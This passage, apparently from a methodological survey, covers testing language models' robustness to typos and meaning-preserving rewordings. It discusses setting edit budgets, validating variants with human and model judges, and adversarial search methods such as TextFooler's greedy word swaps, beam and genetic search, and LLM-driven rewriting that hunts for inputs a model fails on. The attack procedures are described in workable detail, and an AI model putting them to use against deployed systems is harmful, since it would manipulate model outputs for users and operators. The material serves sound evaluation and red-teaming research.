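where $L$ is the number of words. Each word can change only once, the order makes no difference, and anyone can check whether a text belongs by comparing each word with its list.

The program checks each substitute alongside the original words, not alongside the other substitutes, so some combinations are sentences that nobody would write. In one published example, "ca n't wait till this comes out on DVD" becomes "could n't wait unless this comes out on DVD". In another, "The three leads were all good actors" becomes "The three leads was all good actors". Limiting the program to one or two changes removes most of the odd combinations, but it doesn't help if a single substitute is wrong on its own.

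### Choosing the limit

A natural limit for a test about ordinary users is the rate of errors they make. The tester counts the errors in a sample of real messages and sets the limit high enough to cover, say, 95% of the messages, so that the result describes conditions users will meet. The sample has to come from the people the test is about. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who go to court without a lawyer, gives an example of a legal question with a typo every four words. A sample of such people's writing would show whether that rate is typical or extreme, while a limit based on lawyers' emails would probably be too low. Observed errors are also a poor guide to what an attacker might do, because an attacker can add as many errors as the message can contain without losing its meaning.

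Another way to set the limit is to raise it until people no longer agree that the meaning survives, as Morris and colleagues did when they set thresholds by human judgement. This suits a test against an attacker, because it allows every change that would still get the message across. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added typos to 45 prompts from six benchmarks at three settings, then had people judge whether the meaning and the key information survived. At the lightest setting, 88.3% of the variants passed, against 63.3% at the heaviest. A tester who wanted at least 85% of variants to be valid would have to stop at the lightest setting. More than one in ten variants failed even at that setting, so testers would still need to check variants individually.

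Where no single limit is easy to defend, the tester can report results for several. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, at each typo setting that Liu and colleagues used. The last row gives the human judgements, which cover all six benchmarks.

| | No typos | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
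| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| Variants judged intact | – | 88.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |

At the lightest setting, the four models look about equally robust, losing 1.3 to 2.7 points. At the heaviest, GPT-5.2 loses 5.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B loses 19.1. A test at only one setting would have missed how much the gap between models widens. Some of the loss at 0.7 may come from the changed prompts rather than the models, since people judged that more than a third of those prompts had lost something that mattered (last row). GPT-5.2's 91% may mean that it could often still work out the question, or that the judges were strict.

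*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* uses only two levels of editing for its French inputs, but its results also support reporting more than one level. At the low level, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B each changed 4.23% of their answers. At the high level, Qwen3-8B changed 5.89% and Gemma-3-12B changed 6.67%.

Testing at several budgets takes more runs and doesn't give a single number for ranking models. Robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows, but accuracy on a fresh random sample at each budget can. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* found that not every model declined steadily as typos became denser. Chance and grading may each explain some of this. GPT-4.1 nano began several replies with "Likely a typo..." when the prompt had asked for only the letter of an option, and a strict grader might mark those replies wrong.

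## Checking that the meaning has survived

A variant can stay within the limit on changes and still differ in meaning from the original, so the tester has to check for this. A search for failures can produce thousands of candidates, too many for people to read, so most testers leave at least the first pass to a program. The checks that researchers used on small classifiers around 2020 let through a great many bad variants. Language models are better checkers, but they still accept some bad variants, and a search for failures is likely to find these.

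### How the early checks failed

Morris and colleagues examined two leading synonym-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both reject a swap if the embeddings of the two words are too far apart. People compared successful variants with the originals and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum score of 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler's variants averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, so by this standard neither attack generally preserved the meaning.

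In a second test, judges saw a shuffled mix of original film-review sentences and TextFooler's variants, and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They caught 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals.

The team then found that people, on average, agreed that the meaning had survived at cosine similarities of 0.9 between the embeddings of the swapped words and 0.98 between the embeddings of the two texts. They reran TextFooler's search using these values as thresholds and added a grammar checker. The table shows the results for three sets of reviews.

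| Reviews | Human rating before | Human rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences about films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Of the three checks, the word threshold reduced the success rate the most. Without it, the rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar checker.

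Loose checks had also made TextFooler look better than GeneticAttack. TextFooler's developers had reported that it succeeded more often, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both search methods, GeneticAttack's was slightly more successful, whether the checks were loose or strict.

Even the new thresholds don't guarantee that a particular variant is valid. The team chose them to bring the average rating to about 4, and a set with that average can contain many variants that people would reject. A threshold of 0.98 would also exclude most faithful paraphrases.

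Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the bad variants to the lists of substitutes. One attack, PWWS, takes synonyms from WordNet but pools those for a word's different senses, so it could turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in successful attacks on a news classifier. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for another sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

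These shares are approximate because a program decided which sense each word had, and a synonym of another sense may still fit. But PWWS changed more than six words per story on average, so few stories can have had no bad swaps. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimates that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks from four such programs were invalid. That figure depends on a strict standard, which counts an attack as valid only if people rate every swap highly.

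### Why similarity scores and grammar checkers missed the errors

The attacks filtered their word swaps, and Chiang and Lee tested each filter separately. The word embeddings that TextFooler uses give each word a single vector, whatever it means in a given sentence, so a similarity threshold is poor at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms of another sense. It scored 0.627 on this task, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 at separating right-sense synonyms from antonyms, because the developers of the embeddings had designed them to keep antonyms apart.

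For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", the score was 0.433, which is worse than chance. These forms are closer to the original word than real synonyms are, so a higher threshold keeps the wrong verb forms and removes the synonyms.

Sentence embeddings have the weakness described in the section on distances, where the unchanged words outweigh the changed one. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in each news story and found that antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower.

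A grammar checker can't detect a change of meaning in a well-formed sentence, and LanguageTool, the one Morris and colleagues used, also misses many grammatical errors. It relies mainly on handwritten rules for particular mistakes. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. The stricter version of TextFooler often produces variants with wrong verb forms because its similarity threshold favours them and LanguageTool misses them.

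### Asking people

Testers still use human judgement as the standard for automatic checks, and the quality of that judgement depends on what people are asked. Many earlier studies asked how similar two texts were. Texts that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things, so the answers overstate how well word swaps preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked people how far they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." They showed the two texts side by side in random order, highlighted the differences and collected ten answers for each pair.

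*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) notes that readers often overlook a small change of meaning in a coherent text, so highlighting the changes helps. Highlighting doesn't help with a full paraphrase, where nearly every word is different. A tester could instead list what has to survive, such as numbers, names and negations, and ask whether each item has been preserved.

The question put to annotators should also match the tester's criterion for preserved meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* used reworded instructions for models that grade answers, so three annotators judged whether two instructions required the same evaluation task. Their verdicts are better evidence than the average similarity of the instructions' embeddings, which was 0.93. That is well above a common cut-off of 0.80, but it is weak evidence because instructions with reversed meanings also scored above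 0.80 in Frias's audit, described earlier.

If the benchmark has an answer key, the tester can instead have people answer the variant without seeing the original, then compare their answers with the key. This directly catches changes to the correct answer, but it works only for questions that those people can answer.

#### How many judges

One judge is not enough, because people disagree. When Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings on the five-point scale, on average only five of the ten judges chose the most common option. Some of that disagreement was only between "Agree" and "Strongly agree", which a yes-or-no question would avoid.

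A tester who uses several judges needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose that each of three judges wrongly approves 20% of the variants that change the meaning and wrongly rejects 5% of those that preserve it, and that the judges' errors are independent. If a majority decides, 10% of the bad variants get through and fewer than 1% of the good ones are rejected. If all three must approve, fewer than 1% of the bad variants get through, but 14% of the good ones are rejected.

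Real judges' mistakes are not independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured what extra judges add in a related task. They used 348 pairs of English sentences, each judged by about 20 people, in which one sentence should sound more natural than the other. One judge found 47% of the pairs whose label the remaining judges did not support, and a majority of five found 44%. But only 16% of the single judge's objections were correct, compared with 32% of the panel's. The extra judges reduced false alarms but not misses, probably because people were almost evenly split on many of the pairs with unsupported labels. There were only 19 pairs with unsupported labels, so the figures are rough.

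#### Measuring agreement

Two judges who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of variants on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them approves. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The annotators in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reached 0.78.

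Correcting for chance agreement matters most when bad variants are rare. Suppose 95 of 100 variants are valid. A judge who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. A second judge catches four of the five bad variants but also rejects five good ones, and is right 94% of the time. Simple agreement ranks the first judge higher, whereas kappa is 0 for the first and 0.54 for the second. A report is clearer still if it gives the share of bad variants that the judge catches and the share of good variants that the judge rejects. A random sample may contain too few bad variants to estimate the first share, so a tester may have to write some on purpose.

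### Entailment and model judges

Mutual entailment, one of the criteria defined earlier, is easy to check automatically. A model scores how strongly the original implies the variant and how strongly the variant implies the original, and the variant passes only if both scores are high. Both directions are needed because the original can imply a variant that has lost a detail, as when "Maya bought four red notebooks" becomes "Maya bought four notebooks".

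Testers can also ask a language model directly whether two questions are equivalent. Faghih and colleagues had a model decide whether two questions could be used interchangeably in the same context. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses almost the same instruction but adds that the two questions must "carry the same assumptions, and admit the same answer". The addition is useful because the tester will grade responses to both questions against the same answer key.

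*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* combines several checks on paraphrases written by GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each judge, yes or no, whether a paraphrase has the same meaning as the original question. A paraphrase stays in the test only if both judge that it does and it scores above 0.75 for entailment in both directions.

A language model's judgments of entailment agree fairly well with people's. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to decide whether reworded questions were equivalent to the originals. Two people applied the same rules to 150 examples, and the model's kappa was 0.68 with one and 0.64 with the other.

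A high score on a similarity benchmark doesn't show that a judge can detect changes in meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested a small model judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. It counted a score of 4 as a match, although 4 means that the sentences are very similar with minor differences, and a minor difference may change the answer. One of the published paraphrases turns a refusal, "I cannot assist with that", into a change of subject, "Let's move on to another topic".

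If the tester can't check everything, the sample should cover each kind of item. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) describes using two model judges to check 900 items, about 1% of the data, spread across datasets and text lengths. For an expert spot check, Romanou and colleagues sampled 35 items for each benchmark and kind of change. A sample of that size can miss a fair number of errors. If 8% of the variants were bad, a random sample of 35 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

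### How well model judges notice a changed meaning

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it variants with a known error. Kaliutau did this in the experiment described earlier by altering one claim in each of 80 passages. The table shows how many of the altered passages each judge wrongly approved. The totals differ because some calls failed.

| Judge | Rest of passage unchanged | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
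|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Three of the judges were good or nearly perfect when only the altered words differed, so testing a judge on single-word edits will overestimate how well it checks paraphrases. Blatant errors are no better as a test, because every judge rejected every passage that flatly contradicted the original.

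The checklist probably worked both by directing the judges' attention to details and by setting a stricter standard. Its instructions were to reject any change in certainty and any added or missing claim, even if the overall message was the same. Stricter instructions can also make judges reject good variants. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the original only in a heading, compared with 4 of 78 without it. Kaliutau did not test the judges on faithful paraphrases of whole passages, so it is unknown how many more of those they would reject with the checklist.

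*Decodability Is Not Validity* tests the requirement that two judges both approve each edit. A model planted errors in edited product reviews that both judges had accepted, and a simple rule garbled others. Each row of the table covers 50 reviews from one experiment.

| Planted error | gpt-oss-120b approved | Qwen3.8-27B approved | Both approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion reversed | 14% | 8% | 6% |
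| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 68% | 18% | 16% |
| Text garbled | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 88% | 76% | 70% |
| No error added | 98% | 88% | 86% |

Using both judges gave much better results than gpt-oss-120b alone, but hardly better than Qwen alone. If the two judges' mistakes had been independent, about 1% of the reversed opinions would have got past both, but 6% did. Some of these were mixed reviews in which the planted phrase changed only one aspect of the opinion, so they may have been hard for any judge.

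The judges' instructions allowed minor changes of meaning, which explains the high figures for minor facts. That is reasonable when the task is to tell whether a customer is pleased, but in an arithmetic problem, changing a minor fact such as a price can change the answer. The last row shows that the judges were inconsistent. When the texts appeared in a new order, the judges rejected 14% of the reviews they had accepted before.

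Requiring two approvals can eliminate many correct edits. In a separate test on restaurant reviews, the two judges rejected half of the edits that were correct according to human labels. Some of these rejections were for awkward wording, which the labels did not cover.

Suppose a pair of judges approves 16% of bad variants and 50% of good ones, and 5% of all variants are bad. Bad variants then make up about 1.7% of those that pass, about a third of their original share, but the check has also discarded half of the good variants.

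### When the judge is related to the other models

If a tester uses one model, or several from the same company, to write and check the paraphrases, the judge may repeat the paraphraser's mistakes. For example, if the paraphraser takes "€3 each" to mean €3 for all four notebooks, a judge that interprets the phrase the same way will approve the error. Different models can also share mistakes, because they may have similar training. Using one model or one company's models is convenient, because the tester has fewer systems to set up and can use the strongest available model for both jobs. OpenAI made all the paraphrasers and judges named above from *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, as well as both judges in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*.

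There is little direct evidence on how much models' favouritism towards their own writing harms checks of meaning. Gemma, the most lenient judge in Kaliutau's experiment, had also reworded the passages. But it approved nearly half of the altered passages before it had reworded anything, and DeepSeek was just as lenient towards Gemma's rewrites. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gpt-oss-120b approved 90% of one set of its own edits, while a Qwen model approved 61%. gpt-oss-120b also approved more of the edits that people had written, 69% against the Qwen model's 44%. In both cases, general leniency could explain much of what looks like favouritism.

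A judge can also resemble the model under test. Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna check the labels of the sentence pairs described above. When the models picked the better sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the majority of people 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the labels that people did not support, while a single person caught 47%. The gap was smaller for Quebec French pairs, where the models caught 38% to 46% and a single person caught 50%.

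The main model checker also tended to wrongly flag pairs that other models got wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller open models on the pairs whose labels people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on pairs that the checker had wrongly flagged than on pairs it had accepted. Removing every pair it flagged raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of random pairs, but barely changed their ranking. Accuracy was also 13.7 points below average on pairs that one person objected to, so part of the effect is ordinary difficulty.

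These were grammar judgements, and nobody has shown the same thing for paraphrases, though it seems likely. A judge that misreads an unusual but valid wording will reject it, and a similar model under test may well misread it too. The check then removes wordings that would have revealed a weakness, and the model looks more robust than it is. Using a judge from another company helps only in part, since Tang and Qu found the pattern in every combination of checker and tested model. Having people read a sample of the rejected variants would show what the check removes.

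### Why a search finds the invalid variants

Suppose that 2% of the variants that pass a check are invalid, independently of one another. Any one variant is then very likely to be fine. But the probability that a set of 100 contains at least one invalid variant is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87.$$

Suppose a model answers every variant correctly as worded. If each invalid variant has a new correct answer but the tester keeps the old answer key, a full search will record a failure on 87% of the questions, and the model's measured robust accuracy will be 13%. In practice, invalid variants will cluster on questions that are hard to paraphrase, so fewer questions will have one, but a search will still find these variants.

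A search selects invalid variants because they look like failures far more often than valid ones do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of variants that are invalid, $a$ the share of invalid variants that the grader marks wrong, and $b$ the share of valid variants that the model really gets wrong. The share of recorded failures that come from invalid variants is

$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b}.$$

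The table uses $\varepsilon$ = 2% and $a$ = 90%.

| Valid variants that the model gets wrong | Recorded failures that come from invalid variants |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

A random sample of the variants would look the same in all three cases, with 98% of them valid. That sample gives a fair idea of the weakest model's failures, but nearly all of the strongest model's recorded failures are false. The check therefore becomes less adequate as models improve.

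The table assumes that the variants exist before the search starts. A program that creates new variants in response to the model's answers can preserve meaning less often, because it learns which changes are rewarded. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) evaluates a paraphrasing model before and after training it to fool a classifier of financial news. In a small human evaluation, all of the original paraphraser's successful attacks left the correct label unchanged, compared with 59% after training. The success rate rose about eightfold, so if the 59% is representative, the rate of successes that left the correct label unchanged rose less than fivefold.

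A judge inside the search does not solve the problem, because the search can find bad variants that the judge mistakenly approves. Even if the judge wrongly approves only 5% of bad variants, a search that submits 20 bad variants of the same question has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

In one of the attacks Sharma and colleagues adapted, a language model repeatedly rewrites a question. It gains points when the target's answer strays from a supplied document and loses many if a judge finds that the question's meaning has changed. Its instructions suggest adding ambiguity and subtle hints, either of which can easily change the meaning. Agreement between the judge and people had a kappa of 0.64 to 0.68, so the judge could miss some of these changes.

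For attacks that produce thousands of candidates, Sharma and colleagues use an embedding filter during the search, because it takes little compute, and save the better entailment check for the final variants. The final check should be one that the search has not used, since a variant that has passed a check once is likely to pass it again.

### Re-checking the failures

The tester therefore has to re-check the failures themselves, as well as any random sample of the variants. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) changed inputs to three models in 36 ways and checked whether the outputs were related as expected. Three of the paper's authors examined 967 of the recorded failures by hand and found that only 62% were genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs,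 for example when a question had two acceptable answers.

*LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool behind those tests, reports an overall failure rate of 18%, with the share of false alarms ranging from 0% to 70% depending on the transformation and the task. If 62% of all failures were genuine, the true rate would be about 11%. But the authors examined the same number of failures from each combination instead of sampling in proportion, so 11% is only a rough guide. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives examples of how the faults arise, such as a misspelling that changes the meaning.

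Attacks that search harder can be much worse at preserving meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that in a competition to fool text classifiers, human scorers found that only 11% of one team's altered texts kept their meaning, although the automatic score had been far higher. One altered text changed "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid".

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate, which counts only the successes that human annotators judge to have kept the original meaning. If an attack succeeds on 40% of items and annotators accept 62% of the successful variants, the "real" rate is about 25%.

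People still need to check that the meaning has survived when a model judge has approved an edit. Tran presents several harmless-looking edits that changed a model's answer. A separate judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated each edited input equivalent to the original, and Tran concludes that a change in the correct answer cannot explain these flips. That conclusion is too strong, because the same judge accepted "Why did the capital of France" as a version of "What is the capital of France". Readers can check a handful of pairs themselves, but with thousands of failures, people have to check a random sample from each kind of transformation.

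The judges who re-check the variants should not know which ones the model failed on, or they may look harder for faults in those. The tester can mix the failures with variants that the model got right, and add a few pairs with known errors to see whether the judges are paying attention. If the result is an average, the variants that the model got right need re-checking too, because some of them may also be invalid, and removing invalid variants only from the failures would push the average up.

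When a failure turns out to be invalid, the model may still get a valid variant of the same question wrong, because many searches stop at the first failure and leave other variants untried. The tester has to remove the invalid variant and resume the search before counting the model as robust on that question.

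## Searching for a variant that the model gets wrong

If a search finds a valid variant that the model gets wrong, the model is not robust on that question. If it finds none, such a variant may still exist, so accuracy under search is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording, and a search finds failing variants for 30 of the 90. Robust accuracy is then at most 60%, and a better search might lower that limit to 40%. If ten of the 30 variants changed the meaning of the question, they don't count as failures, and the limit from the first search is 70%.

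A tester can also run several searches and count a question as failed if any of them finds a variant that the model gets wrong. Each extra search can only lower the limit or leave it unchanged.

### What each method needs and costs

A search program that receives only the model's answers can detect whether the model gets a variant wrong, but not whether it came close to doing so. If the program also receives the probability the model gives to the correct answer, it can keep the variants that lower this probability and change them further.

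The computation a search needs depends on the number of words $W$ and the number of substitutes $T$ for each. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count $(T+1)^W-1$ variants besides the original. The table applies each method to the earlier example of a ten-word question with five substitutes per word.

| Method | What the tester must see | Most queries for the ten-word question | Failures it tends to miss |
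|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every variant | Answers | About 60 million | None within the set |
| Random sampling | Answers | As many as the tester draws | Rare ones |
| Greedy search, most influential words first | Answers and confidence | 60 | Those that need two changes, neither of which helps alone |
| Beam search, keeping eight texts | Answers and confidence | 1,850 | Those whose early steps look unpromising |
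| Genetic search, 60 texts for 20 rounds | Answers and confidence | About 6,000 | Different ones on each run, because it makes random choices |
| Rewriting by a language model | Answers, and for some methods probabilities | 15 in one set-up described below | Wordings that the rewriter wouldn't produce |

### Trying every variant

If the set of variants is small, the tester can try them all. Four answer options have 24 orders, and the ten-word question has 1,176 versions with at most two changed words. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, testing every variant gives the exact robust accuracy. For 1,000 such ten-word questions, this takes at most 1.2 million queries, and fewer if the tester moves on to the next question after the first failure.

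Testing every variant soon becomes infeasible as the set grows. A typical film review in the experiments by Jia and colleagues had $10^{31}$ variants, which would take about $3\times10^{17}$ years to test at a million queries a second, and one review had $10^{271}$. The tester can shrink the set until it is manageable, but the result then covers only the smaller set.

### Drawing variants at random

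With a random sample of variants, the tester needs only the model's answers and can use the same variants for every model. Lunardi and colleagues generated five paraphrases per question, which resemble a random sample in that nobody chose them for their effect on the models under test.

Suppose a tester draws 300 variants of a question at random and the model answers all of them correctly. Let $q$ be the share of the whole set that the model gets wrong. The probability that $n$ independent draws contain no failure is

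$$(1-q)^n.$$

For $q$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, this is about 0.049. If more than 1% of the set failed, a clean sample would be less likely still, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the set fails. In general the limit is

$$q \le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Thirty clean draws give a limit of about 10%, and it takes three million to bring the limit down to one in a million.

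The formula does not depend on the size of the set, so sampling is practical even for very large sets. But 1% of $10^{31}$ variants is $10^{29}$, so a model that passes all 300 draws may still fail on a huge number of variants, and a single failure would make it non-robust on that question.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If a program picks one of the six possible words at random for each position in the ten-word question, it changes more than eight words on average. Only about one draw in 50,000 changes two words or fewer. Three hundred draws without an error therefore provide almost no evidence about light edits, which may matter most. To test light edits, the tester can first choose how many words to change and then choose the words.

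Finally, the 95% confidence applies to each question separately, not to a whole benchmark. If a model failed on 1% of the variants of each of 1,000 questions, and 300 variants of each question were sampled, about 49 questions would still show no failures.

### Robust to most variants or to all of them

Sampling can support a weaker claim than correctness on the whole set. Call a model probabilistically robust at $x$, with tolerance $\delta$, if

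$$\Pr_{x'\sim p}\big[c(x')=1\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the variants come. With $\delta$ = 1%, the model may fail on one draw in a hundred, whereas correctness on the whole set allows no failures at all.

A model can be robust by one standard and not by the other, as BERT was in the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier.

As with the earlier choice between an average and a minimum, probabilistic robustness usually suits a test about ordinary users, and correctness on the whole set suits a test against an attacker. For ordinary users, the distribution $p$ should be as close as possible to what they write, and the tolerance should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for film trivia, but it means 10,000 wrong answers to a question about drug doses that people ask a million times.

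### Changing one word at a time

A greedy search makes the change that looks best at each step and does not go back. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used one in TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program whose faulty variants came up earlier. It works in four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn, record how much this changes the model's confidence, and rank the words by their influence. Leave out common words such as "the" and "when".
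2. For the most influential word, list up to 50 words with similar vectors. Remove any that are a different part of speech or change the sentence embedding too much.
3. Try each remaining substitute. If any of them changes the model's answer, return the one that stays closest to the original text.
4. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the confidence most, if there is one, and move on to the next word.

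Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "a warm and funny film" is a positive review. Deleting "funny" lowers this to 70% and deleting "warm" lowers it to 85%, so the search replaces "funny" first. Replacing it with "amusing" gives 80% and with "comical" gives 60%, so the search keeps "comical". It then replaces "warm" with "tender", which lowers the confidence to 45% and changes the answer to negative.

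The number of queries grows roughly in line with the length of the text. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries per film-review sentence of about 20 words and 4,403 per news article of about 885 words.

The search misses failures that occur only when two changes are made together. Suppose "comical" and "tender" each left the confidence at 95%, but using both lowered it to 40%. The program would discard each word after testing it alone and never try the pair. The search also needs confidence scores, so a tester who receives only written replies can't use it in this form.

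### Keeping several candidates

A beam search tries every substitute in every position and keeps the best few texts, for example eight. It then tries every further substitution in each of those texts. A text that ranks fifth after one change can therefore still lead to a failure after three.

A genetic search starts from a population of altered copies of the input. In each round it favours the texts that have lowered the model's confidence most and combines them in pairs, taking some words from each. It then changes one randomly chosen word in each new text. Yoo and colleagues tested a version with a population of 60 and up to 20 rounds. A genetic search can find pairs of changes that a greedy search misses, because it can keep a change that doesn't immediately lower the model's confidence.

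### Comparing searches under the same constraints

TextFooler's greedy search seemed better than GeneticAttack's genetic search only because TextFooler checked meaning less strictly. Morris and colleagues showed this by running both searches with the same checks against a BERT classifier, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews.

| Checks on the variants | Search | Attack success | Average queries |
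|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |
| Loose (TextFooler's own) | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| Loose (TextFooler's own) | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |

Under the strict checks, the genetic search succeeded on only about a dozen more sentences than the greedy search and used about 160 times as many queries. Switching from the greedy to the genetic search raised the success rate by 1.4 points with strict checks and 3.9 points with loose ones, while loosening the checks raised it by at least 80 points.

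A tester should therefore vary the search and the constraints separately. To compare two searches, the tester keeps the model, the questions, the permitted changes, the checks and the search budget the same. To compare two sets of constraints, the tester keeps the search the same. Yoo and colleagues describe a study that broke this rule. It claimed that its search was better than GeneticAttack's, but it used none of GeneticAttack's constraints for preserving meaning.

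Yoo and colleagues then compared more searches, allowing each the same changes. The table shows results against BERT with synonyms from WordNet. The film reviews are single sentences, and the Yelp business reviews are much longer. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: queries | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
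| Greedy, most influential words first | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, words in random order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Beam, keeping eight texts | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Particle swarm search, a relative of genetic search, moves each text towards the best ones found so far. It found variants that the classifier got wrong for 74.9% of the Yelp reviews, so the influence-ranked greedy search must have missed failures on at least 20% of the reviews, and the beam search on at least 7%. Running only the greedy search would have made the classifier look much more robust than it was.

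Ranking the words by influence hardly helped here, but it raised success on Yelp from 72.3% to 91.9% when the substitutes came from HowNet, another database of word meanings.

Beam search did at least as well as genetic search in all nine of the tests against BERT, which combined three datasets with three sources of substitutes. Morris and colleagues' result is therefore not enough reason to prefer genetic search. Beam search also needed fewer queries than genetic search on the two datasets of short texts. It needed more on Yelp, where the influence-ranked greedy search did better than beam search when the search budget was small. These classifiers are now of historical interest, but text length and the number of queries available still matter when choosing a search for a current model.

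### Letting a language model propose rewordings

Word swaps can't produce most paraphrases, so recent search methods use a language model to write the variants. Fu and Barez (2025) note in *Same Question, Different Words* that it is still hard to find the meaning-preserving paraphrase on which a model does worst.

#### Searching with answers alone

Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, built a search called MaSTer that needs only the written answers of the model under test. One language model rewrites a problem, and the model under test answers it. A third model, the verifier, checks whether the rewrite kept the meaning and whether the answer is wrong. The rewriter then uses the verifier's feedback to produce another rewrite. The program runs five of these loops at once, each with up to three rewrites, and stops when a rewrite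 keeps the meaning but gets a wrong answer. It needed an average of 4 to 12 queries per problem, depending on the model and the benchmark.

On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, the search found versions that Llama-3-8B got wrong for 64% of the problems it had solved. For the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the figure was 27%. Hou and colleagues also tried problems from AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition, with GPT-5 as both rewriter and verifier. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 87% to 67%, a loss of about six problems out of 30.

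Some of the variants do more than reword the question. In one, a man buying glasses also buys a vase for $10, and the problem asks for the price of the glasses alone. Llama-3-8B correctly calculated that price as $64 but then added the price of the vase. The extra purchase doesn't change the correct answer, but a tester who wants to measure only the effect of paraphrasing should not count this variant.

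Some failures may also occur because the model's answers vary between runs, rather than because of the new wording. Hou and colleagues gave a small reasoning model the original GSM8K problems with random variation switched on, repeating them as many times as the search had queried the model. It answered 39% of the problems wrong at least once, compared with 62% under the search.

#### Searching with probabilities

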